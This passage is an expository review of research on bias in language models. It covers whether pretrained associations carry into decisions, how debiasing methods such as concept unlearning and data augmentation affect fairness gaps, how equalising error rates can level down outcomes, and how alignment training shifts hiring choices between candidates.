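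In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether intrinsic bias predicts extrinsic bias. They worked with word embeddings, an older technology that gives each word one fixed list of numbers. They made the embeddings more or less biased, measured each version with the word embedding association test, and trained systems on them to resolve pronouns or detect hate speech. Across hundreds of trained systems, intrinsic and extrinsic bias had a moderately high correlation in a few conditions, and no correlation or a negative one in most.

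Later work traced part of this result to mismatched measurements. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis using the same words in both kinds of test. The correlation became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed near zero for hate speech. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that a strong correlation disappeared (r² = 0.025) when the intrinsic measure used a different dataset from the task. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) found that only some of the intrinsic measures it tested closely tracked bias in an occupation classifier. A weak correlation can therefore mean that bias did not transfer, or only that the two tests measured different things.

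Steed and colleagues used a more direct test, changing the pretrained model and looking for changes in the fine-tuned one. One of their tasks was to predict people's occupations from about 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. An employer could use such a classifier to find candidates, so an error could keep someone from getting an interview. The researchers compared how often the classifier correctly identified people's occupations when their biographies had used "she" and when they had used "he".

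Projection weakened the pretrained model's links between pronouns and occupations, but the fine-tuned classifier hardly changed. Even at γ = 50, the pattern of disparities across occupations correlated at 0.96 with the original pattern. The classifier still recognised male surgeons at 1.3 times the rate for female surgeons. A version of RoBERTa with random weights instead of pretrained ones had much the same disparities after fine-tuning (a correlation of 0.93).

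The fine-tuning data explained far more of the final bias than the pretrained model did. A 10% rise in the share of "she" biographies within an occupation went with a 6.5% rise in the ratio of women's to men's true positive rates. A reduction in the pretrained model's bias as large as the one projection achieved for nurses went with a change of only 0.5% in that ratio. Bias before fine-tuning correlated with bias after it (0.43 across occupations), but most of this correlation seems to arise because the web text used for pretraining and the biographies used for fine-tuning contain similar stereotypes.

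Pretraining still made the bias harder to remove later. When Steed and colleagues balanced the number of men and women in each occupation, the pretrained model's disparities stayed the same. In their other task, detecting toxic comments, they deleted every comment that mentioned groups such as gay people. This removed the original pattern of bias only in models without pretraining. A pretrained model had already learned how people use the word "gay" online.

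Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated the experiments with BERT, a similar model, and also found that changes to the pretrained model had little effect. They then cleaned the biographies more thoroughly, deleting the 75 words that BERT represented as closest to "he" or "she", and the disparity shrank for every occupation.

None of these tasks is close to the clinic's. *Benchmarking Intersectional Biases in NLP* (Lalor, Yang and colleagues, 2022) came closer. Its ten tasks included predicting people's health literacy, numeracy and trust in doctors from what they wrote. A hospital could use such predictions to decide who needs a simpler explanation or extra help. The researchers divided one group's rate of positive predictions by another's, adjusting for real differences between the groups, so that a ratio of 1 means equal treatment.

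For numeracy, BERT's ratio between women and men was 1.21 before debiasing and 1.19 after. When the researchers combined gender with race, age, income and education, the ratio was 3.23 before and 3.04 after. The other debiasing methods they tried on BERT, including counterfactual data augmentation, gave similar results. Since the methods targeted gender, they could be expected to do little about the other characteristics, but a hospital's patients differ in all of them at once. Debiasing barely changed accuracy.

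### When the user prompts the model instead

By 2025 many organisations had stopped fine-tuning models and instead described the task in a prompt. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, argued that the earlier findings did not apply to prompted models and could give developers false comfort.

The researchers tested four models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on sentences that mention two occupations and a pronoun. In half the sentences, either occupation could fit the pronoun. For each occupation, they calculated how much more often a model chose it for "he" than for "she". They did this once by letting the model continue the text, which they counted as intrinsic bias, and again by asking a multiple-choice question in a prompt. Across 40 occupations, the correlation between the two measurements was at least 0.94 for every model.

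A second test, in which models answered questions about people from different groups, gave strong correlations for age (at least 0.98), socioeconomic status (0.99) and physical appearance (0.79). Correlations were moderate for religion (0.69), sexual orientation (0.47) and nationality (0.42). Changing the examples in the prompt never brought the correlation for gender below 0.90, with up to 100 worked examples, many chosen to contradict stereotypes.

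There are good reasons why prompting and fine-tuning might differ. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to fit thousands of labelled cases, so it can overwrite an old association or teach a new one. A prompt supplies few labels or none, so the model relies on what it already associates with a group. The models also differ. RoBERTa fills in missing words and has at most a few hundred million parameters, while the prompted models predict the next word and are many times larger.

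But the studies also addressed different questions. Steed and colleagues changed the pretrained model and looked for an effect. Sivakumar and colleagues compared two measurements of the same model, using the same sentences and formula for both. That removes the mismatch in earlier work, but it also makes a high correlation much easier to get. Sivakumar and colleagues say they make no claim about causes.

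A correlation also doesn't measure how much the biases shrink. If three occupations have biases of 60, 40 and −50 points and a prompt cuts them to 30, 20 and −25, the correlation between the old and new values is 1, even though each bias has halved. Similarly, the average bias of the largest model, Llama 3 70B, fell from 22% to 10% under a plain prompt, and the study still counts this as strong transfer.

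The average for the smaller Llama 3 8B also obscures a difference between sentence types. Under a plain prompt, its bias was 49% on ambiguous sentences but only 7% on sentences with a single right answer, so the model relied on the stereotype mainly when the sentence didn't determine the answer.

This may explain why a newer study found almost no transfer. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, with Chilean surnames that suggest an upper-class or an ordinary background. The study measured association by having the models divide 100 points among universities or schools of different status for each surname. It measured decisions by having them score invented applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each applicant appeared several times with identical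 qualifications but a different surname.

Seven of the eight models clearly associated upper-class surnames with high status, often very strongly. Gemini gave these surnames 62 more points for high status than common ones. But the surnames had little effect on the models' decision scores. In five models, including Gemini, the effect of an upper-class surname was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. Llama 4 Maverick showed the largest average advantage, at about a tenth of a standard deviation. Across the eight models, the correlation between the strength of the association and the surname's effect on decisions was 0.20, which is indistinguishable from zero.

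Eight models are too few to rule out a real correlation, and nearly all the effects are close to zero, which leaves little variation for a correlation to explain. The size of the effects is more informative. The applicants came with clear evidence on four criteria, and in the main test the models had explicit weights for combining them. A clinic's notes may be vaguer, and a quota forces choices between patients with nearly equal scores. The study did not test such choices because it compared average scores, not selections.

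### Balancing two answers

Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, went back to changing the model, using newer models and data about income, jobs and credit. They developed Fairness-Aware Concept Unlearning (FACU), applied it to Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (2 billion) and Phi-3 Mini (3.8 billion), and then used the modified models to make predictions about people.

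The training material consists of questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with the possible answers "women" and "men". One answer fits the stereotype and the other contradicts it. Suppose the model gives the stereotyped answer a probability of 0.06 and the other 0.02. Counting only these two answers, their shares are 75% and 25%, and the stereotype gap is the difference, 0.50. A gap of 0 means the model has no preference between the two answers.

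FACU trains all of the model's weights to minimise a total of four terms. Let p(s) be the probability of the stereotyped answer and p(a) the probability of the other:

L = −λ₁ · E[−log p(s)] + λ₂ · E[−log p(a)] + λ₃ · E[(p(s) − p(a))²] + λ₄ · KL

E means the average over the questions, and the λs are weights that the researchers choose.

- The unlearning term makes the stereotyped answer less likely. The quantity −log p(s) grows as p(s) shrinks, and the minus sign in front rewards the model for making it grow.
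- The learning term makes the opposite answer more likely.
- The gap term penalises any difference between the two probabilities, in either direction.
- The last term, a Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's predictions on neutral questions have moved from those of the original. It keeps the model from forgetting how to write.

Plain unlearning, which Arzaghi and colleagues ran for comparison, uses every term except the gap term. Its two main terms keep pushing the model even after it reaches equality, because the unlearning term continues to improve as p(s) approaches zero and the learning term is optimal only when p(a) reaches 1. The stereotyped answer's share fell from 81% to 0% in Gemma and from 71% to 1% in Phi, leaving both models almost completely biased in the other direction. In Llama, it fell only from 78% to 70%.

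The gap term adds the missing limit on the correction. Its effect is proportional to p(s) − p(a), so it shrinks as the two probabilities converge and reverses if the model overshoots. With all four terms, the stereotyped answer's share ended at 53% in Llama, 45% in Gemma and 49% in Phi.

The researchers conclude that all four terms are necessary, but their tests with terms removed are less clear. In Gemma, the learning term alone left a gap of 0.074, slightly smaller than the full method's 0.092. The inversion appeared when the unlearning and learning terms were used together without the gap term. In Llama, however, no partial version came close to the full method.

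FACU was less effective against other kinds of gender stereotype. On CrowS-Pairs, which tests many of them, Llama's gap fell only from 0.616 to 0.427 and Phi's from 0.631 to 0.600. Much of what FACU taught the models was specific to questions about money and work, which should have given it an advantage in the next stage, where all the tasks were about those subjects.

### From the stereotype gap to the decision gap

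Arzaghi and colleagues used three public datasets. ACS Employment contains 22,835 census survey records from Utah, and the task is to predict who has a job. Adult contains 48,842 older census records, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. German Credit contains 1,000 loan applicants, and the task is to label each one as a good or bad risk. They turned each record into text ("sex is Male. age is 31") and used the models both as feature extractors for a simpler program and as fine-tuned classifiers.

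The table shows the results for the classifiers, before and after FACU. The parity gaps are between men and women.

| Model | Stereotype gap | Parity gap, ACS Employment | Parity gap, Adult | Parity gap, German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.560 → 0.059 | 0.051 → 0.045 | 0.308 → 0.303 | 0.050 → 0.118 |
| Gemma | 0.614 → 0.092 | 0.047 → 0.039 | 0.313 → 0.303 | 0.107 → 0.078 |
| Phi | 0.418 → 0.029 | 0.075 → 0.073 | 0.342 → 0.331 | 0.138 → 0.070 |

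Arzaghi and colleagues read these results as encouraging. They also measured equalized odds and the difference in accuracy between men and women, for a total of 27 comparisons across the classifiers. FACU improved the result in 23 of them, and overall accuracy did not change significantly. In paired tests, the parity gap and equalized odds improved significantly (p = 0.019 for both), but the accuracy difference did not (p = 0.089).

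These are sign tests, which count how often a measure improved and ignore by how much. Llama's improvement of half a percentage point in the parity gap on Adult counts as much as Phi's seven points on German Credit. The gap improved in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. A fair coin would come up heads at least eight times out of nine about 2% of the time, which is the p-value. The nine results are also not fully independent, since they share three models and three datasets.

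Averaged over the three models, the stereotype gap fell by 89%, from 0.531 to 0.060, but the average parity gap over the nine combinations fell by only 5%, from 0.159 to 0.151. In a group of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the original Llama classifier would predict a high income for 308 more men than women on Adult, and the repaired classifier would do so for 303 more. Equalized odds improved somewhat more. On Adult, for example, Phi's score went from 0.399 to 0.362, where 0 is ideal.

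Fine-tuning probably explains why so little changed. The records state each person's sex, and the labels show that more men than women have high incomes. A classifier can learn that pattern from the labels regardless of any association between women and loans in the pretrained model. This fits what Steed and colleagues found with much older models. The results with feature extractors were similar, since the simpler program also learns from the labels. Llama's parity gap on Adult went from 0.302 to 0.299.

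The largest changes were on German Credit, but they are also the least trustworthy. The dataset has only 1,000 records, so a few people can move the gap by several points. About 70% of the applicants are good risks, so approving everyone would be right about 70% of the time. None of the fine-tuned classifiers did that well, with or without FACU. The gap rose from 0.050 to 0.118 for Llama and fell from 0.138 to 0.070 for Phi, but both changes are weak evidence of whether FACU did harm or helped.

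The parity gap on ACS Employment is hard to interpret for another reason. In these records 51% of men and 41% of women had jobs, so a perfectly accurate classifier would have a parity gap of 0.10. The original models' gaps were already smaller than that, so reducing them further does not obviously make the predictions fairer. A gap can also shrink because a model becomes less accurate for the people that debiasing is meant to protect.

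Arzaghi and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments "do not establish a direct or monotonic relationship" between intrinsic bias and fairer predictions. It would have helped if they had also reported predictions from the models that plain unlearning had inverted. If a Gemma that always gives the counter-stereotyped answer made nearly the same predictions as a balanced one, that would show that the stereotype gap has very little effect on them.

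### Adding a second repair

A clinic can debias a model both before putting it to a task and at the task stage. Arzaghi and colleagues combined FACU with two task-stage methods.

Counterfactual data augmentation added a copy of every training record with the person's sex switched and the label unchanged, so sex no longer predicted the label in the enlarged dataset. Used alone, it helped some classifiers and not others. Phi's equalized odds score on Adult improved from 0.399 to 0.305, more than with FACU, while Gemma's stayed at 0.315.

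The most striking result came from combining FACU with augmentation in feature extractors. On ACS Employment, Llama's parity gap was 0.084 originally, 0.071 with FACU, 0.080 with augmentation and 0.014 with both. Gemma and Phi showed the same pattern, and accuracy rose slightly. The combination narrowed the gap far more than the separate effects would suggest, and the study does not explain why. On Adult, however, it narrowed Llama's gap only from 0.302 to 0.288.

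Arzaghi and colleagues report significant gains on all three fairness measures when FACU is combined with augmentation. The average results for the classifiers are more mixed. For instance, the accuracy gap between men and women narrowed in six of the nine cases, widened in two and stayed the same in one. Augmentation also doubles the training data for every new task. On ACS Employment, each pass through the data took 100 minutes instead of 50. FACU needs to run only once per model.

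In self-debiasing, the user asks the model to explain which answers rest on stereotypes, or to reconsider its first answer without relying on them. This changes neither the weights nor the training data. In pronoun experiments by Sivakumar and colleagues, self-debiasing slightly increased Llama 3 8B's bias, from 28% to between 29% and 30%.

Arzaghi and colleagues saw a stranger failure when they asked models without fine-tuning to reconsider their answers. Llama's accuracy fell from 66% to 34% on ACS Employment and rose from 32% to 68% on Adult. Each pair of figures adds up to 100%, as it would if Llama had treated the request as a sign that its answers were wrong and reversed nearly all of them. The parity gap did not change, because reversing every answer leaves the size of the difference between the two groups' rates the same.

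Self-debiasing worked better after fine-tuning, but its effects were unpredictable. Combined with FACU, it cut Llama's parity gap on ACS Employment from 0.051 to 0.007 but more than doubled Phi's, from 0.075 to 0.157. On German Credit, the same combination left Gemma with an accuracy of 48%. The paired tests showed no significant improvement over the original models.

All three datasets are prediction benchmarks without a quota, so any number of people can get a yes. The parity gaps therefore do not show who would get the clinic's 20 calls. Arzaghi and colleagues caution that the effects may differ for rankings. To find out, the clinic could rank the same 200 notes with the original and debiased models and compare the top 20 from each.

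## Whether a smaller gap makes anyone better off

Suppose a clinic ranks its patients with a debiased model and finds a smaller gap between two groups. The model may now be finding patients it used to miss, or it may be missing more patients in both groups. The gap alone doesn't show which, because the difference between two rates can shrink whether the rates rise or fall.

For example, a health service uses a classifier to choose who receives a message about a vaccine. Groups A and B each include 200 people who need the message. The original classifier finds 80% of those in A and 70% of those in B, so the equal opportunity gap is 10 points. The table shows three ways to cut the gap to 2 points.

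| Result | People reached in A | People reached in B | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 160 (80%) | 140 (70%) | 300 | 10 points |
| B gets better service | 160 (80%) | 156 (78%) | 316 | 2 points |
| A loses places to B | 152 (76%) | 148 (74%) | 300 | 2 points |
| Both get worse service | 124 (62%) | 120 (60%) | 244 | 2 points |

In the last row, the classifier misses 20 people in group B whom the original classifier would have reached, although the intervention was meant to help B. It also misses 36 such people in group A. If the service sends a fixed number of messages, 56 more of them now go to people who don't need one. An audit that reported only the gap would rate all three results the same.

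Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down, which means achieving equality by making every group worse off or by bringing better-served groups down to the level of the worst-served. They are mainly concerned with losses to one group that do nothing for the other, so the third row of the table, where B gains what A loses, is a different case. They blame the habit of measuring fairness only as a difference between groups. Lowering a rate is also easier than raising one, because a classifier can miss more people simply by ignoring information it has, but to find more it needs better information or must accept more false alarms.

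A measured gap can shrink without any change to the model. *On Bias and Fairness in NLP* (Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and Ramzan, 2023) tested toxic-comment classifiers on ordinary data and then on data that mentioned each group equally often in the same kinds of sentences. On the second dataset, RoBERTa's gap in true positive rates between racial groups fell from 0.127 to 0.011, but its gap between religious groups rose from 0.030 to 0.160.

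### A no-harm condition

Zhu, Stureborg and Fain (2023), in *Do Not Harm Protected Groups in Debiasing Language Representation Models*, looked for levelling down in a task related to hiring. They imagined a hospital that uses a language model to identify surgeons from their online biographies and advertises a job to them, so a surgeon the model misses never sees the advert.

Their data were short biographies, each labelled with one of 28 professions and as male or female. For each profession, they measured the true positive rate for men and for women, such as the share of female surgeons whom the classifier identified as surgeons. They tried four debiasing techniques:

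- Equality of opportunity adjusts the classifier to narrow the equal opportunity gap, while keeping accuracy as high as possible.
- Decoupled classifiers are separate classifiers for men and women.
- Counterfactual data augmentation adds gender-switched copies of the training text, as described earlier.
- Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) is a repeated form of the projection described earlier.

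Zhu and colleagues proposed a set of evaluations called xGAP-Debias, where x is any measure of how well the classifier serves a group. An intervention achieves "base satisfaction" if x is no worse for the protected group after debiasing than before (the no-harm condition) and the gap in x falls substantially. "Advanced satisfaction" also requires that the other group be no worse off. The protected group is whichever started with the lower rate, so it is women among surgeons and men among nurses.

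The table gives the average results of five runs. The typical gap is the root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared gap across professions, so gaps in opposite directions do not cancel out. The last two columns show how many professions met each standard, treating any fall in the gap as enough.

| Technique | Typical gap (points) | Women identified | Men identified | Base satisfaction | Advanced satisfaction |
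|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.65 | 80.58% | 78.70% | | |
| Equality of opportunity | 11.98 | 73.35% | 71.41% | 8 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Decoupled classifiers | 15.61 | 80.57% | 78.67% | 13 of 28 | 6 of 28 |
| Data augmentation | 14.15 | 80.56% | 78.51% | 14 of 28 | 4 of 28 |
| INLP | 12.11 | 78.90% | 76.77% | 12 of 28 | 6 of 28 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that debiasing either fails to narrow the gap or narrows it but leaves the people it was meant to help worse off. Equality of opportunity fits that description well, since it lowered the rates for both men and women by about seven points. INLP lowered each by about two. But data augmentation narrowed the typical gap by 1.5 points and lowered the overall rates by at most 0.2, which is little evidence of harm.

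Results for single professions show how differently a gap can change.

| Profession and technique | Men identified | Women identified | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers, equality of opportunity | 45% → 35% | 59% → 37% | 14 → 2 |
| Surgeons, equality of opportunity | 62% → 40% | 36% → 37% | 26 → 3 |
| Psychologists, equality of opportunity | 62% → 74% | 65% → 48% | 3 → 25 |
| Dietitians, data augmentation | 56% → 62% | 76% → 79% | 20 → 17 |

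Teachers are a clear case of levelling down. The classifier already served men worse, and after debiasing it found even fewer of them. For surgeons, the gap almost closed, but women's rate rose by less than one point while men's fell by 22. The hospital would have shown its advert to far fewer men and hardly any more women. Levelling down is not inevitable, though. For dietitians, both groups gained and the gap still narrowed.

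An intervention can pass the no-harm condition by doing almost nothing. Decoupled classifiers met the base standard in 13 professions but reduced the typical gap by only 0.04 points. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend the condition as an entry test, to be applied before considering an intervention's other merits. Chance also affects the result, so a small fall in one profession means little. INLP's rates for a single profession often had a standard deviation of 5 to 10 points across the five runs.

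The no-harm condition compares a system with its predecessor, which may have been poor. Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose minimum rate constraints, which require a system to meet a fixed standard for every group. If the vaccine service had to find at least 75% of the people who need the message in each group, only the result in which B gets better service would pass. But someone has to choose the minimum, and the service may not be able to reach it with its classifier and budget.

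### Side effects in newer models

Zhu and colleagues tested simple classifiers built on older language technology, so the size of the losses is weak evidence of what would happen with a model a hospital might use in late 2026. Studies of newer models have often checked for side effects with one overall score. *Fairness Mediator* (2025) tested four LLaMA models on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and understanding. Counterfactual data augmentation lowered accuracy by 1.83% on average, while the study's own method, which adjusts a model's internal activations, barely changed it.

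*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation* (2025) found that debiasing could make models more biased and their language less coherent. It occasionally did severe damage to models' language abilities, which larger models withstood better. Sivakumar and colleagues also reported both accuracy and bias for debiasing prompts, but only on tasks such as their pronoun test.

None of these measurements would reveal levelling down in the clinic's list. A model could score as well as before on a general exam and still identify fewer of the patients in one group who need a call. The clinic would have to count how many patients from each group who need a call appear in the top 20, and compare those counts before and after debiasing.

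### Choosing the right outcome

Levelling down can also happen when a model's scores are accurate, if someone changes the cut-offs to equalise error rates. Coots and colleagues illustrate this with the lung cancer score discussed earlier. At a single cut-off of 2% risk, the score missed a larger share of cancers in Hispanic and Asian patients than in Black and white patients. Cut-offs of 2.3% for Black, 2.1% for white, 1.3% for Asian and 1.1% for Hispanic patients would bring the share missed to about 15% in every group, but doctors would miss more cancers among Black and white patients than at 2%.

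Lower cut-offs for Hispanic and Asian patients would find more cases among them, but only by screening people at low risk. Coots and colleagues treat a 2% risk as the point at which the expected benefits of a scan equal its drawbacks, which include complications from biopsies. People below that point can therefore expect to lose more than they gain from a scan, and some members of every group could end up worse off. This argument assumes that the risk score is accurate and that 2% is the right cut-off. If the score underestimated Hispanic patients' risk, a lower cut-off could help them.

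Research on an earlier kind of software showed that the choice of what to predict can matter more than the choice of fairness criterion. Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex conditions extra help, such as a dedicated nurse. These programmes are expensive, so the systems use commercial software to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used algorithm at a large hospital, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment if their scores were above the 97th percentile.

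The algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care, and it was well calibrated for cost: care for Black and white patients with the same score cost about the same. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. For a given number of conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year than white patients' care, which Obermeyer and colleagues attribute to barriers to care and to how the health system treats Black patients.

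They then trained three new models that differed only in their target. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost from emergencies and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The patients chosen by the last model had 14.8% of all the active chronic conditions in the data, compared with 10.5% for those chosen by the total-cost model. Some white patients would have lost their places, but the same number of places would have gone to patients with more chronic conditions overall.

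In a separate simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the original cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a model would have to predict. The developer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients, and a new target that combined health and cost reduced it by 84%. These results show who would qualify for the programme under a different target, but not whether those patients would become healthier.

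### Loans that lower credit scores

A fairness intervention can give a group more of something and still leave it worse off. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied this possibility with a mathematical model of a bank. A borrower who repays gains 75 points on their credit score, and one who defaults loses 150. If ρ is the probability that a person repays, the expected change from a loan is

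Δ = 75ρ − 150(1 − ρ)

The average change is zero when ρ, the chance of repaying, is two-thirds. Out of 100 borrowers who each have a 70% chance of repaying, 70 gain 75 points and 30 lose 150, for an average gain of 7.5 points. At a 50% chance, borrowers lose an average of 37.5 points.

The effect on a whole group depends on how many people at each score get loans:

Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x)

Here π(x) is the share of the group with score x, τ(x) is the probability that the bank lends to someone with that score, and Δ(x) is the expected change in score for a borrower who starts at x. People who get no loan keep the same score. Liu and colleagues call it "active harm" when Δμ is negative, which means the group's average score falls.

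In one simulation, a bank lost four times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan, so it could profit only from people with at least an 80% chance of repaying. People with a 67% to 80% chance of repaying would benefit from a loan on average, but a bank seeking only profit would refuse them. Some pressure to lend more could therefore help a disadvantaged group. But as the bank lends to people who are less likely to repay, the group's average gain shrinks and eventually becomes a loss.

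Liu and colleagues estimated these quantities from 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, comparing Black and white people. Demographic parity led the bank to lend so much to Black people that their average score fell. It did not fall under equal opportunity or when the bank maximised profit. This result depends partly on the relative size of the groups. To lend to the same share of each group, the bank can lend more to the minority or less to the majority. When the minority is small, lending more to it costs the bank less than turning away profitable customers in the majority.

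The result depends on the bank's costs. When a default cost the bank ten times as much as a repaid loan earned, the bank lent more cautiously and neither fairness criterion caused active harm. Liu and colleagues proved that equal opportunity can cause harm in cases where demographic parity brings improvement, and that it can lead a bank to lend less to a disadvantaged group than it would with no constraint. If the bank underestimates how likely a group is to repay, both criteria become more likely to help.

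The data on scores and repayment were real, but the researchers chose the 75-point gain and 150-point loss, and they followed only one round of lending. A credit score also misses some effects on well-being, such as when a loan keeps a borrower's business open. The simulation is therefore better evidence that a fairness criterion can backfire than of how often it does. A criterion could also backfire in outreach if patients who got an unnecessary call were less likely to answer the next one.

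Liu and colleagues suggest a more direct approach, in which the bank limits how much profit it will give up and then chooses the loans that most improve the disadvantaged group's average score. This requires predicting accurately how a loan will affect a borrower. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) proposes learning this from records of how earlier applicants fared. But these records take years to collect, and borrowers' circumstances may change in the meantime.

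### When equality is worth a loss

Some people would accept a loss in accuracy for the sake of equality. A group that has long had trouble getting care may value equal access for its own sake, as well as the total number of patients served. Coots and colleagues, who argue for judging algorithms by their outcomes, accept a version of this view for kidney transplants. More than half of the American candidates on the waiting list in 2021 were likely to die or leave the list before receiving a kidney. Policymakers might reasonably want some parity between racial groups, even if that sometimes put a healthier Black patient ahead of a sicker white patient.

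Coots and colleagues ask policymakers to make that choice openly. An alternative would be to give doctors a formula that underestimates Black patients' kidney function, so that more of them qualify for a transplant. But doctors also use the formula to diagnose kidney disease and choose drugs, so an underestimate could lead them to treat Black patients for disease they do not have.

The argument for equality is strongest when one group's loss is another's gain, as with kidneys or the clinic's 20 calls. People can then disagree about how much weight each group's interests should get. In the surgeon example, men's rate fell by 22.18 points and women's rose by 0.81. Supporters of that change should know that they are valuing a point for women about 27 times as much as a point for men, though someone could defend that weight.

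In the teacher case, both groups lost, so no amount of extra weight on the worse-off group would justify the change. The same is true of the vaccine messages when both groups get worse service. Someone who cares most about the worst-off group, or who wants everyone to reach a decent minimum, would reject these changes. A defender would have to argue that equality itself is worth more than what both groups lost. Mittelstadt and colleagues reply that making people worse off for no one's benefit shows a lack of equal concern for them and weakens solidarity. They conclude that levelling down is rarely justifiable in practice, partly because developers seldom collect the evidence needed to defend it.

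Some interventions appear to reduce accuracy only because accuracy is measured against the wrong target. In the study by Obermeyer and colleagues, the patients chosen by the model that predicted illness accounted for 12.1% of total costs, compared with 16.5% for those chosen by the model that predicted costs. A health system that judged accuracy by spending would have seen a serious decline, even though the programme would have reached sicker patients.

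## What alignment training does to choices between people

Alignment training can act as a fairness intervention in allocation even if nobody designed it for that purpose. Some of the training examples teach a model how to talk about groups, for instance to discuss women in engineering without stereotypes and to refuse requests for racist abuse. Developers collect these examples mainly to improve conversations, but the norms the model learns from them can also influence how it chooses between members of different groups. When a clinic asks the model which of two patients should get a call, the answer may therefore reflect this training, even if the clinic has never tried to debias the model.

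Some developers release a model both before and after alignment, so researchers can give the two versions the same choices and compare the results.

### Hiring decisions before and after alignment

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, made this comparison for ten aligned models. They tested 29 models in total, of which 20 were aligned, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and nine were pretrained.

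Their candidates applied for jobs in 177 occupations that cover nearly half of American employment. For each occupation, the researchers drew 100 profiles from public data on the education, experience and skills the work requires. They wrote eight résumés from each profile, each stating a different combination of whether the candidate was a man or a woman, Black or white, and disabled or not. Each model then made 70,800 choices between two candidates from different profiles.

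Because the candidates differed in qualifications as well as identity, the researchers could estimate how much weight a model gave to each:

log [P(select i) / P(select j)] = Σ β Δd + Σ δ Δq + λ Δp

Here Δd is the difference between candidates i and j in group membership (1 if only i is a woman, −1 if only j is, and 0 otherwise), Δq is the difference in a qualification such as years of education, and Δp indicates which candidate came first in the prompt. The weights are β, δ and λ. If group membership makes no difference to the choice, β is zero.

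The aligned models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men (β = 0.119), Black candidates 8% more often than white candidates (β = 0.079), and disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled candidates (β = −0.066). Between an equally qualified man and woman, they would choose the woman about 53 times out of 100. The advantage for women was about as large as that of one more year of education. Every aligned model favoured women and all but two favoured Black candidates, while some favoured disabled candidates and others favoured non-disabled candidates.

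The table shows the weights for the ten matched comparisons.

| What the weight is for | Pretrained | Aligned | Growth in the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | 0.026 | 0.126 | 396% |
| Being Black | 0.019 | 0.096 | 413% |
| Being disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | 152% |
| One more year of education | 0.021 | 0.097 | 352% |
| One more year of work experience | 0.094 | 0.399 | 326% |
| Higher grades (one standard deviation) | 0.142 | 0.496 | 249% |
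| Technology skills | 0.088 | 0.295 | 235% |
| Better general skills (one standard deviation) | 0.074 | 0.304 | 310% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that alignment amplifies the role of identity in hiring. The first three rows support this conclusion, but the other five complicate it, because alignment also raised the weight on every qualification by 235% to 352%.

Pretrained models often fail to follow instructions, and their choices here were close to random, so the formula explained almost none of them. Every weight grows when choices become less noisy, even if the model's priorities stay the same. To separate this effect from a real change in priorities, we can divide the weight on identity by the weight on a qualification in the same model. By this measure, being a woman was worth a little over three months of work experience before alignment and a little under four after. For Black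 candidates the advantage rose from 2.4 months to 2.9, and for disabled candidates the penalty fell from 4.4 months to 2.6.

The effects change in the same directions when we compare them with the other qualifications. Depending on the qualification, alignment increased the advantage for women and Black candidates by 10% to 53% relative to the effect of that qualification, and reduced the relative penalty for disability by 25% to 44%. Most of the amplification therefore comes from the model becoming more decisive about everything.

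The larger figures still matter to a candidate with an equally qualified rival. After alignment training, a disabled candidate's chance of winning such a contest fell from 49.1% to 47.8%, and a woman's chance against a man rose from 50.6% to 53.2%. But the pretrained models were even-handed because they chose nearly at random, so employers would not want to use them for hiring.

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) reports a similar comparison with ten other pairs of models, using names to signal race and gender and graduation dates to signal age. Alignment shifted decisions only slightly towards Black and female applicants. It made the models 3.6% less likely to call back applicants over 45 than applicants under 35, and eight of the ten models moved in that direction.

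Aligned models also agreed with one another much more, probably because they all gave more weight to qualifications. This hurts weaker applicants, because almost everyone eventually gets a chance when screening is near-random. The share of applicants whom the models consistently rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. Among aligned models, that share ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups, mainly because of age.

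Bone and colleagues traced the age bias in one model family, Olmo, to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. They could do this because the Allen Institute for AI publishes versions of Olmo from the middle of training. Supervised fine-tuning also did the most to improve the model's selection on qualifications, so a developer could not simply leave it out.

### Why disabled candidates gain less

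Olmo's developer also publishes its training data, so Wang and colleagues could look for why disability differs from race and gender. They examined 110,295 safety conversations from the data used to align Olmo 3. The conversations came from three collections about harmful requests and when a model should refuse them, not from examples of hiring.

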